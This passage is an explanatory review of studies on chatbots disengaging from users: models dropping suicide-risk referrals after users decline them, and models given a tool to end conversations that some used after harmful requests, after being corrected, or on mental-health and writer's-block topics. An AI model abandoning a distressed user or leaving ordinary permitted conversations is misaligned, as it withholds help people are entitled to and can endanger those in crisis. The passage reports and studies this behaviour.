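*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examined how chatbots responded when users with suicidal thoughts declined a therapeutic referral up to ten times. The chatbots that gave up soonest included all four Claude models tested and models from DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. Giving up early could mean abandoning the user or respecting a refusal, so persistence alone doesn't measure help. The researchers also changed the subject to see whether the chatbot would return to the referral unprompted, which is closer to testing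 whether help continues when the distress is no longer being discussed.

*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025), the most direct test of withdrawal, gave models a way to end conversations. Depending on the model and the method, they left 0.28% to 32% of the real conversations that the researchers had them continue. After allowing for errors in the method, the researchers estimate a rate of 0.06% to 7% in actual use. Most exits had nothing to do with a suffering user. Some models left after harmful requests or when a user corrected a mistake.

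Conversations about mental health concerns or writer's block could also lead a model to leave. The reason stated in the output of Qwen, a family of language models, was the difficulty of handling such an emotional topic. This sounds like empathic distress, but Ensign and colleagues warn that a model's account of its own reasons can be unreliable. A language model also normally receives no reward while it talks to a user, so leaving doesn't end a penalty as it could for an agent in the corridor. It may simply have learned from its training text that people withdraw from emotional conversations.

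When an agent leaves a conversation, the effect on the user is the same whatever made it leave. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a tool for ending conversations but instructed the model never to use it when a user might be suicidal or in a mental health crisis.
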